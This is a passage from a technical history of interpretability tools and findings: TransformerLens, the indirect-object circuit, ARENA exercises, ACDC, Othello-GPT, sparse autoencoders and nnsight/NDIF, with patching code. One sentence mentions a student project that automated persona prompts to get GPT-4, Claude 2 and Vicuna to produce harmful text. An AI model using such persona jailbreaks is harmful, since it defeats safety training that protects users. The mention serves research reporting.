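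Separate, folded matrices for each head also allow some analyses without a prompt. Multiplying the embedding, a head's value and output matrices, and the unembedding shows how attending to each token affects the output logits. For GPT-2 small, the full product has 50,257 rows and columns, or about 2.5 billion entries. The library's `FactoredMatrix` class can find its nonzero eigenvalues without building it, because the product passes through a bottleneck of 64 dimensions and shares those eigenvalues with a 64 × 64 matrix. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that a head copies tokens, since attending to a token then tends to raise that token's own logit. Nanda's notebook computes the eigenvalues for all 144 heads in a few seconds.

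### Finding the heads for indirect object identification

The TransformerLens notebook applies activation patching to a names task like the one introduced earlier. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to a store and Mary hands milk to someone, so the correct next word is "John". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Mary" with "John". The script below adapts the notebook's code to patch one attention head at a time.

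```python
import torch
from functools import partial
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer
import transformer_lens.utils as utils

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")

text = "After John and Mary went to the store, {} gave a bottle of milk to"
clean = model.to_tokens(text.format("Mary"))
corrupted = model.to_tokens(text.format("John"))
john = model.to_single_token(" John")
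mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")

def logit_diff(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, john] - logits[0, -1, mary]).item()

clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
clean_ld = logit_diff(clean_logits)
corrupted_ld = logit_diff(model(corrupted))

def patch_head(z, hook, head):
    z[:, :, head] = cache[hook.name][:, :, head]
    return z

scores = torch.zeros(12, 12)
for layer in range(12):
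    for head in range(12):
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[
            (utils.get_act_name("z", layer), partial(patch_head, head=head))])
        scores[layer, head] = ((logit_diff(logits) - corrupted_ld)
                               / (clean_ld - corrupted_ld))
```

`to_single_token` stops with an error if a name takes more than one token, which catches one of the silent mistakes described earlier. `get_act_name` turns the short name `z` and a layer number into the full name of a hook point. The hook function uses that name to look up the matching activation in the cache, so the same function works in every layer.

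The logit difference, "John" minus "Mary", is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. The model prefers the right name both times, but by a larger margin on the clean prompt. One likely reason is a bias towards "John" that becomes visible only after weight processing. Folding the last LayerNorm creates a bias for every token in the vocabulary, and these biases favour "John" over "Mary" by 1.3 whatever the prompt, which on its own would make "John" 3.7 times as likely as "Mary". This does not affect the recovery score, because the bias cancels when one logit difference is subtracted from another, but a researcher who looked only at the raw difference on one prompt could mistake the bias for part of the mechanism.

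The beginning-of-sequence token also affects the model's output. TransformerLens adds it by default because attention heads that are inactive on an input tend to attend to the first token, and this makes that first token one outside the prompt's text. On a similar prompt that starts with the name "Claire", the logit difference is 6.754 with the token and 2.782 without it. Some of that gap may come from the tokenizer, which splits "Claire" in two when no space precedes it.

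The head search takes 144 patched runs, plus one clean and one corrupted run. It shows which heads matter but not at which word they act. To follow the information through the prompt, the notebook patches the residual stream instead, one layer and one position at a time. With 12 layers and 17 tokens, including the extra token at the start, this takes 204 runs. Testing every head at every position would take 2,448.

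In the early layers of the residual-stream grid, only the second name matters, because the two streams start out identical everywhere else. Patching at that position restores almost all of the clean behaviour until heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information to the last token, after which the last position matters. Causal attention in GPT-2 only lets information flow forwards, so the ten positions before the changed name always give zeros, and a script could skip those 120 of the 204 runs.

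### The circuit that Redwood Research found

A team at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, had already taken this task much further. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained GPT-2 small's behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28. On the notebook's clean prompt, where "Mary" occurs twice, the circuit works roughly like this:

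1. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "Mary" to the first, which registers that the name has occurred before. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last token. There they turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. They include the heads in layers 7 and 8 that appear in the patching grid.
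3. The name movers then copy the remaining name, "John".

The last two classes are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right answer, and backup name movers, which do little in a normal run but take over when a researcher ablates the main ones. An ablation can therefore make a name mover look less important than it is.

Wang and colleagues used causal interventions to find these heads, then tested the circuit they form against three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model, complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if every head in it makes a difference. The results supported the circuit but also exposed gaps in it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that the full model's accuracy on the task was only 79.7 per cent.

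Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien, two of the paper's authors, published code for it that uses EasyTransformer. Nanda's library had therefore supported a major result before it was renamed TransformerLens or released on PyPI. This is good evidence that the library was useful for serious research, but not that the result depended on it. Vig and colleagues had already searched all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small in 2020 with their own scripts, and a funded team of five could have written its own hooks.

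Other people could also build on the published code. Nanda followed the paper with a list of questions it had left open, including what the MLPs contribute and when backup heads take over. Conmy suggested comparing other models. He reported that a GPT-Neo of the same size solves the task by combining MLPs, while Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 all seemed to use the same method as one another. TransformerLens could load both families, so a reader could begin either comparison by changing the model's name in a script like the one above.

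## Courses, problem lists and the first independent results (2023–2024)

Newcomers to interpretability research had to learn how a transformer computes its output and what hooks and caches are for. From 2023, much of the material that taught them this used TransformerLens.

### The ARENA exercises

The most extensive course is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, an in-person bootcamp in London that also puts its exercises online. Callum McDougall wrote the interpretability exercises. O'Rourke and McDougall, in *ARENA 2.0*, describe the second run, which lasted six weeks from 22 May 2023 and gave eight days to transformers and interpretability. They drew much of that chapter from Nanda's open material. ARENA's materials for the third run, in early 2024, set the exercises in this order:

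1. Write a transformer from scratch, then generate text with it.
2. Use TransformerLens to find induction heads in a two-layer model.
3. Choose from six optional sets. One finds the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Others interpret tiny models trained on bracket strings or modular arithmetic, reproduce Anthropic's work on superposition, or steer GPT-2 XL by adding vectors to its activations.

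Learners write the attention and MLP code themselves before they use a library that hides it. Participants in the second run seem to have valued this. They rated the structure of the interpretability chapter's material a median of 9 out of 10, and complained that later chapters relied on libraries that hid the details they needed to understand.

The exercise written up in *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* took one self-taught learner about eight hours, most of it on ARENA's material. Participants in ARENA's autumn 2024 run said that the interpretability week would have taken them 3.7 weeks alone, even with the same exercises. ARENA reported that participants in the January 2026 run raised their average confidence in identifying circuits from 4.2 to 8.7 out of 10. Both ARENA results are self-assessments by people the organisers selected, with no comparison group.

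The classes were small, with roughly 150 people in seven runs. Five people attended the first run full-time, about 16 answered the exit survey for the second, and 11 attended the third. The fourth took 33 from about 350 applicants, and the next three took between 27 and 29 each. More people used the exercises remotely. After the second run, the course's Slack group had over 300 members and its website had had more than 2,800 unique visitors. *Unit 2* of an online course from another organisation, BlueDot Impact, starts with the same two exercises and makes the rest optional.

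In a comment on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, McDougall called TransformerLens "invaluable to the creation of ARENA". O'Rourke and McDougall also think new researchers choose interpretability over other safety work partly because it has plenty of teaching material. If both judgements are right, the library brought people into the field partly through the exercises it made possible. But O'Rourke and McDougall give other reasons for the subject's appeal to beginners, including fast feedback, many open problems and little need for computing power. The bootcamp also needed funding, which included the £245,895 grant in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) and a later one of £817,200.

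### Finding something to work on

Learners who had finished the exercises could find research questions in Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts begun at the end of 2022. The series sorted the problems into nine categories and graded each problem by difficulty, from A to D. Nanda expected a beginner with some preparation to finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks. A B problem would take at least several weeks, and a C problem could take an intern two or three months. The D problems were rough ideas that still needed developing into projects.

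One problem is to work out how a one-layer transformer adds five-digit numbers, and whether its method resembles the known method for modular addition. Another is to find out whether GPT-2 small has other backup heads like those in the names circuit. Jay Bailey put all the problems in a spreadsheet where people could leave contact details and look for collaborators.

Nanda also advised beginners to prepare by writing GPT-2 without copying, working through the TransformerLens exercises, and then replicating a paper or choosing a problem. His time estimates for this preparation add up to between 35 and 100 hours, though he said he was extremely uncertain about them. He advised people to start with small models, and thought that models much above seven billion parameters were not worth the trouble.

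Stefan Heimersheim (StefanHex) promised in his 50-line tutorial to get readers doing practical research in one weekend. The first prompt included "Alex Hart" and later repeated "Alex", so the model should predict "Hart" next. He changed the surname to "Carroll" in a second prompt and patched the residual stream between the two runs to see where the surname was stored and when it moved.

In GPT-2 small the movement is spread over several layers, so he switches to a two-layer model, where the steps are easier to see. A head in the first layer writes information about "Alex" into the position of "Hart". A head in the second layer, working at the repeated "Alex", uses that information to find "Hart" and copies it. Together they form a simple induction circuit. Colab sometimes ran out of memory when running his notebook, and a reader posted a version that fixed the crashes.

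*Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* was written by Nanda for a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, an organisation that hosts AI safety research events. It required little preparation. Entrants were to watch a video on transformers, skim his TransformerLens demonstration, copy it into a new notebook and pick a problem. He expected them to make progress on A problems and perhaps some B problems, but told those studying small language models not to expect to finish. People who wanted to write little code could look for patterns in the texts that most strongly activate a neuron, which he had already collected on a website called Neuroscope.

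Beginners could also talk to more experienced researchers. TransformerLens' maintainers invite users to a Slack for open-source interpretability to discuss new uses of the library and larger contributions to it. Mentors were harder to find, as Nanda warned in his problem list. MATS, originally the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, pairs trainees with established researchers, and Heimersheim wrote his tutorial in its winter 2022 cohort. Nanda later mentored a MATS cohort of 15, six of whom ranked ARENA's material among their three most useful resources. The same people often had the library, the exercises and a mentor who had written the library, so it is hard to credit their achievements to any one of the three.

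The gallery on TransformerLens' project page is also limited evidence of independent use, because Nanda is an author of five of the eight works it lists as "involving" the library. He is an author of two of the four discussed below.

### Modular addition

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer they had trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7, because the sum is 120. Nanda was working independently, and Chan was at UC Berkeley.

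They trained the model on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right, but learned to answer the rest only much later. Researchers at OpenAI had named this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained model turns each number into an angle. For a whole number $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The model represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$, and combines them through the identity

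$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$. This reaches its maximum only when $c$ is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. With a single value of $k$, however, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The model uses five values. A wrong answer that comes close for one of them is usually well off for the others, so adding the five scores widens the gap.

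The same analysis explained the delay. As training went on, removing the five frequencies from the model's output hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more, well before its accuracy on new pairs rose. The trigonometric method was therefore forming gradually while the test results barely changed. Afterwards the model lost the answers it had memorised, and its accuracy on new pairs improved sharply. Nanda told Filan in February 2023 that he expected some models to keep mechanisms that were useful only early in training, though he knew of no example.

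With a library like TransformerLens, recording every activation for all 12,769 pairs takes a few lines of code. But the researcher still has to think of applying a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Without it, the stored activations look like arbitrary numbers.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues later trained similar networks on modular addition and found that some used a different algorithm, depending on details of the architecture (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the analysis from addition to other mathematical groups and found only mixed evidence that separately trained networks learn the same solution.

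### Argument names in Python

Heimersheim and Jett Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied a language model that Nanda had trained. It has no MLPs and only 32 attention heads, so they could examine all of them. Their task was to complete the description of a Python function's arguments. In a prompt like this one, the next word should be `text`:

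```python
def save(self, path, mode, text, size):
    """write a report

    :param path: folder name
    :param mode: type of access
    :param
```

The model has to identify `mode` as the last argument described and `text` as the argument that follows it in the first line. Roughly, a head in the first layer adds information about `mode` to the position of `text` in that line. A head in the second layer links the later `mode` to the earlier one, and a head in the third carries the result to the final `param`. Heads in the last layer then find `text` and copy it. Composition means that one head uses what an earlier head wrote. This chain needs three levels of it, while the induction circuit in Heimersheim's tutorial needs only one.

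TransformerLens could already load the model, and its hook points let the pair patch each head at each position without writing any code for the model itself. They still had to find a task hard enough to be interesting that such a small model could do. They also had to notice that one head does different jobs in different parts of the prompt, which a single patching score for that head would have mixed together.

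Researchers automating the search for circuits soon adopted the docstring circuit as a test case, because it was one of the few whose components were already known.

### Automatic circuit discovery

Finding circuits by hand took a long series of patching experiments, each chosen based on the results of the last. Arthur Conmy, Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated much of this process in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Conmy was an independent researcher at the time, and his co-authors were at University College London, Cambridge and FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation.

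The ACDC algorithm treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects two nodes if the later one can receive the earlier one's output. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each edge, it replaces the value with the one from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the model's output probabilities then move from those of the full model. It deletes the edge if they move by less than a threshold set by the user. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

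ACDC was tested on a circuit that other researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 small. The circuit makes the model prefer to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number greater than 32. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

Because TransformerLens names every component in a regular way, a program can list the edges and patch them one after another unattended. A researcher still has to choose the behaviour, write clean and corrupted prompts that isolate it, and pick the threshold, which determines how large the circuit is, and then explain what the 68 edges do.

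ACDC is also slow, because it runs the model again for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed a faster method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They estimate each edge's effect from the gradient, the rate at which the measured result $L$ changes with an activation $a$:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

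Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge at once. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, but it recovered the known circuits better overall than ACDC did. Conmy worked on both methods, which came out within a year of each other.

### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues, mostly at Harvard, trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input is only a list of moves, and *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether it nevertheless keeps track of the pieces. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take an activation as input and predict whether a square is black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were wrong on about 2 per cent of squares and linear ones on about 20 per cent, which suggested that the model stores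 the board in a complicated form.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda loaded Othello-GPT into TransformerLens and showed that it represents the board linearly. He trained linear probes to predict whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Probes on the later layers were nearly always right.

The choice of labels matters so much because a linear probe can't multiply two of its inputs. Let $s$ be 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The model stores $st$, which is 1 when the piece belongs to the player to move. To recover the colour $s$, a probe would have to multiply $st$ by $t$. The stored labels suit the model's task, because it predicts moves for both sides under the same rules.

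Nanda then moved the residual stream along the direction that the probe had found for one square. The model treated the piece there as belonging to the other player, and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy, because a probe can read information that the model never uses. TransformerLens made it easy to read and change the activations, but the important step was replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", which Li's team could have tried with the code it already had.

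Nanda later published a fuller version of the work with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper.

### Sparse autoencoders and SAELens

These studies mostly treated heads, neurons and whole layers as the parts of a model. This works less well if a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, because a single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders gave researchers a different set of parts to study, and from late 2023 many turned to them instead of searching for circuits among heads.

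A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. It expands an activation $x$ into a longer vector $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error in $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of $f$,

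$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

and the penalty pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. For GPT-2 small, $x$ might have 768 entries and $f$ 24,576. Researchers look at the texts that activate an entry of $f$ and try to say what it represents, perhaps a topic or a piece of grammar. They can also change that entry and put the rebuilt activation back into the model. Since $\hat{x}$ never matches $x$ exactly, this alters the model's output even when nobody has changed a feature, and researchers often add the missing part back to avoid it.

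In spring 2024 contributors added a class to TransformerLens, `HookedSAETransformer`, that inserts trained autoencoders into a model at its hook points. Meyer removed it at the last minute before version 2.0 and directed its users to SAELens, a separate library by his predecessor, Joseph Bloom, that both trains and runs autoencoders. SAELens used TransformerLens to obtain the activations and kept its hook point names, so an autoencoder for the residual stream entering GPT-2's ninth layer belongs to `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`. Separating the two libraries let each change at its own pace, but SAELens still depended on TransformerLens for the models it could study.

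The change of direction made Nanda's problem list outdated. In July 2024 he added a note that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems, partly because it does not mention sparse autoencoders. The reputation of sparse autoencoders later suffered too. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, reported that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than sparse autoencoders did, and lowered the priority of its work on autoencoders.

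### Many studies of the same small models

Ready-made exercises make some research much easier than the rest. A newcomer with a working notebook for GPT-2 small, a tested set of prompts and a known circuit will probably study something similar. The results may add little to one another, and may not hold for larger models or less tidy tasks. ARENA's reports give some support to this worry. The listed topics for the interpretability week were the same in January 2026 as in September 2024, and included TransformerLens, induction heads and indirect object identification. O'Rourke and McDougall thought that interpretability took up too much of the 2023 course compared with other kinds of safety research.

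Nanda wrote that a beginner's failed project was still "a big win" if the person gained skills and experience, and he never promised that beginners would produce important findings. He recommended replicating papers because it leads naturally into original work. Some repetition was also scientifically useful, as when researchers trained more small networks on modular addition, a task that Nanda's team appeared to have settled, and learned that it has more than one solution. Such checks take little compute on a small model, but they can't show whether the findings apply to a large one.

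The projects participants chose were more varied than the exercises. Of the four final projects that O'Rourke and McDougall single out, one examined a network that solves mazes, another looked for signs of truthfulness in GPT-2 XL, and a third followed information through long prompts. The fourth automated a way of getting GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B to produce harmful text by giving them personas, without looking inside the models.

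If the aim was training, what people did next matters more than how novel their first projects were. About 30 researchers from 18 organisations wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), including several who had worked on the results above. The paper lists Nanda and Conmy at Google DeepMind, Heimersheim and Chughtai at Apollo Research, and Bloom at Decode Research. These people stayed in the field and did well, so their careers are weak evidence about the average learner. One participant in the second ARENA run, replying to its report, described going several months with little or no funding. They wanted to work on AI safety but saw a good chance of taking a job making AI systems more capable instead.

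## pyvene, nnsight and shared access to very large models (2023–2025)

Nearly all the findings described so far come from models that fit on one GPU. In July 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Few academic groups own that much hardware, and those that do still have to write code that spreads the model over several machines. A team at Northeastern University that includes David Bau built nnsight and a shared computing service so that researchers could experiment on such models without owning the hardware or writing that code. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) argued that independent researchers cannot examine how closed models work, and that models with published weights have drawbacks too.

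### What 184 interpretability papers studied

*NNsight and NDIF* first tries to measure how far interpretability research has fallen behind the available models. It starts with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field by Ferrando and colleagues. It then excludes surveys, tutorials, library descriptions, papers without experiments, work from before 2019, and work that covered only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models, which leaves 184 papers.

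For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that scored below 40 per cent. They also found that in 2019 and 2020 the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and that by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

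One survey's reference list is not a random sample of the field, and researchers whose papers appeared in early 2023 must have chosen their models before the better ones came out. The team also had to estimate scores for some models, usually older ones like BERT, by using the score of the model closest in size. But counting only the largest model in each paper probably understates the concentration, since researchers may have done most of their work on a smaller one.

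The team is more tentative about the cause of the gap. They accept that good open-weight models did not exist for part of the period, and suggest that engineering and infrastructure "may also" explain it. *NDIF*, a later conference abstract for neuroscientists, attributes the focus on small models to computational constraints without hedging.

The 40 per cent threshold does not support this explanation very well. The difficulties the team describes begin with models too large for one machine, such as one with 530 billion parameters that needs a terabyte of GPU memory. But Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scores about 60 per cent and runs on a single GPU. Hardware costs can explain why few papers studied the largest models, but not why most stayed with models that score little better than guessing.

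The advantages of GPT-2 small described earlier (low compute needs, ready-made exercises and known circuits) are a better explanation here. The team counted papers and did not ask researchers why they chose their models, so the survey does not show how much these advantages mattered compared with a lack of access. If access was the main obstacle, researchers should have moved to larger models once the shared service opened, but the survey ends in 2024, too early to show this.

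### baukit and pyvene

TransformerLens could load only the models that somebody had converted for it. Researchers who wanted to study another model could use a library that attaches hooks to that model's original code. Bau published one such library, baukit, in 2022, with utilities for recording and editing activations much like his `Trace` class described earlier.

pyvene, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2024, works at a higher level. The user describes an intervention in a configuration, and pyvene adds the hooks that collect or overwrite the activations. Both libraries run experiments on the researcher's own hardware, so neither helps somebody who cannot load the model. Wu later made pyvene run on top of nnsight as well.

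### Three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman started nnsight under his own GitHub account. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to October 2023. The nnsight team released a preprint in July 2024 and presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

Their main example changes three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and reverses the meaning of its answer. After "The truth is the", the changed model continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The neurons are in the MLP of layer 16, and the script reaches them through the input of the module that projects the MLP's neurons back to the residual stream:

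```python
mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]
prompt = "The truth is the"
```

With PyTorch's own hooks, the experiment then takes six lines:

```python
def pre_hook_fn(module, input):
    input[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10
hook = mlp.register_forward_pre_hook(pre_hook_fn)
inputs = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")
out = lm(**inputs)
hook.remove()
```

With nnsight it takes three:

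```python
with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

Three of the six lines define, attach and remove the hook. The nnsight library does this for the user and also tokenizes the prompt. The whole script shrinks only from 16 lines to 12, because both versions have to load the model, find the module and print the answer.

nnsight's advantage grows with the number of places in a model that a researcher wants to read or change, because each one usually needs its own hook function in PyTorch but only one more line in nnsight.

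The `remote=True` in the first line sends the experiment to the team's servers. Without it, the same three lines run on the user's own machine.

### The intervention graph

Unlike TransformerLens, which replaces a model's code with its own, nnsight keeps the original code and wraps each module in an object that gives access to the module's input, output and gradients. It works with any PyTorch network, not only language models, and users don't have to convert the weights or check the conversion. However, they have to work with each model's own module names, unless they use nnterp, a library built on nnsight that standardizes them.

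The indented block after `with` is the tracing context. In the published design, the model has not yet run when Python reaches `mlp.input`, so there is no activation to return. nnsight returns a proxy, which is a placeholder for the future value. Each operation on a proxy adds a node to a graph and returns another proxy. When the block ends, nnsight does the following:

1. It adds hooks to the modules that the user accessed and starts the model.
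2. When one of these modules runs, its hook carries out the part of the graph that depends on it.
3. It frees each value once no remaining operation needs it, unless the user has called `.save()` on it.
4. It removes the hooks and returns the saved values.

A user who forgets `.save()` therefore loses the result.

The finished graph is the intervention graph. *NNsight and NDIF* defines it by starting with the model's own computation, which it writes as $C = (V, A, E)$. $V$ contains the values, $A$ the operations and $E$ the arrows between them. Each arrow leads from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces. An edit by the user is another graph of the same kind, $C' = (V', A', E')$. Two sets of arrows connect the graphs:

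$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The arrows in $\mathcal{G}$, called getters, carry values from the model to operations in the edit. The arrows in $\mathcal{S}$, called setters, carry values from the edit back to operations in the model. In the example, a getter takes the neuron activations out of the model, the edit changes three of them to 10, and a setter returns the result to `down_proj`.

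The combined graph must not contain a loop. If a getter takes the value $v_i$ to the operation $a'_j$, and a setter takes $v'_k$ to $a_l$, then no path of arrows may lead from $a_l$ to $v_i$ or from $v'_k$ to $a'_j$. For example, a researcher can read the output of layer 5, double it and write it into layer 10, but can't read layer 10 and write the result into layer 5 in the same run, because layer 10's output depends on layer 5's. The rule applies only within one edit, where the written value depends on the value read. The example above can write to layer 16 and then save the model's final output because nothing from that output returns to layer 16.

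nnsight can write the graph to a file in JSON, a common text format. Researchers can then store an experiment separately from the model, keep track of its versions, or send it to another computer. The library can also test a graph with fake tensors, which have a shape but no contents. This catches some mistakes, such as an index that is too large, before the real model runs.

In a post on PyTorch's developer forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, the nnsight team writes that they considered an interface in the style of Penzai, a similar tool for JAX (Google's alternative to PyTorch), but chose Python's `with` blocks.

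### The current version runs ordinary Python

nnsight no longer builds its experiments this way. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, which the developers wrote for coding assistants, describes a design that it labels "v0.5+". nnsight now takes the code out of the `with` block before Python can execute it, compiles it, and runs it in a separate worker thread alongside the model. When the code asks for a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it. The thread then receives the real tensor instead of a proxy, and the model waits until the thread asks for another value or finishes.

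NDIF's *Releases* (2026) dates version 0.5.6 to 29 September 2025, so the change came by then at the latest, within months of the conference. The documentation for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, still describes code that works with real tensors and runs in step with the model. In the syntax of NDIF's *nnsight*, the ablation from the beginning of this report, which silenced attention in GPT-2's sixth layer, looks like this:

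```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
prompt = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

with model.trace(prompt):
    model.transformer.h[5].attn.output[0][:] = 0
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()
```

With real tensors, users can run ordinary Python inside the block. They can print an activation, or write an `if` statement that changes a later layer only when an earlier activation exceeds some value. This did not work in plain Python with proxies, because the value did not yet exist when Python reached the `if`.

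The new design also requires users to access modules in the order the model runs them. If the code accesses layer 5 and then layer 2, layer 2 has already run, so nnsight stops with an error or the program hangs waiting for it. The graph was less strict because nnsight attached each operation to the module it depended on, whatever the order of the lines.

Activation patching needs care for a similar reason. A user can put the clean and the corrupted prompt into one batch and write a separate block of code for each, and nnsight runs each block in its own thread. If both blocks access the same layer, the second may try to use the clean activation before the first has stored it. The user has to add a barrier, a line at which each thread waits for the other. Without it, Python raises an undefined-variable error.

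Another mistake is easier to miss because nnsight only gives a warning. When a model generates several tokens, the user can loop over the steps with `tracer.iter[:]`. That loop has no fixed end, so it is still waiting for another step when generation stops, and nnsight skips any code after the loop. The documentation for version 0.8.4 still advises users to give the loop a fixed number of steps.

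nnsight can also reach values inside a module, which normal hooks can't. TransformerLens does this with hook points in its own version of the model. nnsight rewrites the module's `forward` method while the program runs, so that users can read or change the result of each operation in it under an automatically generated name such as `attention_interface_0`. In GPT-2, that operation returns what the heads computed, followed by the attention weights. An example in the guide for extracting attention patterns takes the first of the two and calls it `attn_weights`, so a user who copied it would save the wrong tensor without seeing an error.

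Because nnsight exposes the original modules, its users still face the tuple problem described earlier. The guide treats the output of a GPT-2 layer as a tuple, while the documentation for version 0.8.4 describes it as a plain tensor. A test with a single prompt would not reveal that code had mistakenly treated a tensor as a tuple.

Other people have built on nnsight despite these changes. Callum McDougall wrote an nnsight tutorial for the third run of ARENA. The library circuit-tracer, which graphs how a model's features influence each other, added nnsight in January 2026 as an alternative to TransformerLens for loading models.

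### Sharing one copy of a large model

Northeastern runs the computing service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The US National Science Foundation funds the project, and Open Philanthropy supported several people who worked on it.

On an ordinary university cluster, each researcher reserves GPUs, loads a private copy of the model and keeps the GPUs occupied until the work is done. NDIF loads each model once and leaves it running for everyone. A researcher's own computer needs only the names and shapes of the model's parts, not its weights.

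In the published design, a remote experiment goes through these steps:

1. nnsight converts the intervention graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF, which puts it in a queue for the requested model.
2. If the model is spread over several GPUs, every GPU receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the parameters.
3. When the graph needs an activation that is split between GPUs, NDIF joins the pieces, carries out the user's operations and splits the result again.
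4. One GPU collects the saved values and places them in storage, from which nnsight downloads them into the user's program.

The server returns only the values that the user saves. A researcher who wants a logit difference can compute it on the server and download one number per prompt, much as Garcon's users reduced data with a probe before returning it.

Users can also group several runs in a session, which waits in the queue only once. In the guide's example, a session takes a layer's output on the prompt "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" and inserts it into a run on "Shaquille O'Neal plays the sport of" without sending the activation off the server.

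Version 0.3.0 added remote training in August 2024, according to NDIF's *Changelog* (2024). The paper includes code that trains a small set of extra weights for a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the server and sends back only those weights.

In the version the paper describes, NDIF ran requests for a shared model one at a time, though the team planned to combine several users' requests in one batch later. They tested the queue with up to 100 simulated users, each requesting one layer's output from Llama-3.1-8B. The median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waits also became less predictable.

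### Running strangers' code

Garcon ran any Python function a user sent it, so each Anthropic researcher needed a separate copy of the model. On a shared copy, a careless or hostile function could have changed the weights for everyone else or read their data. In NDIF's published design, the server receives a list of known operations instead of a program. Users work with a copy of the parameters, so their edits disappear after the run. Some companies release weights only to people who have accepted a licence, and NDIF relies on Hugging Face to check this when a user downloads the skeleton.

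The protection the graph provides doesn't automatically extend to the newer design. Code in a tracing context is now ordinary Python, and according to the guide, `print` statements in a remote experiment run on the server and come back as log messages. A server that runs strangers' Python has to restrict or isolate it in some other way, a problem the list of operations largely avoided.

### Who can use NDIF

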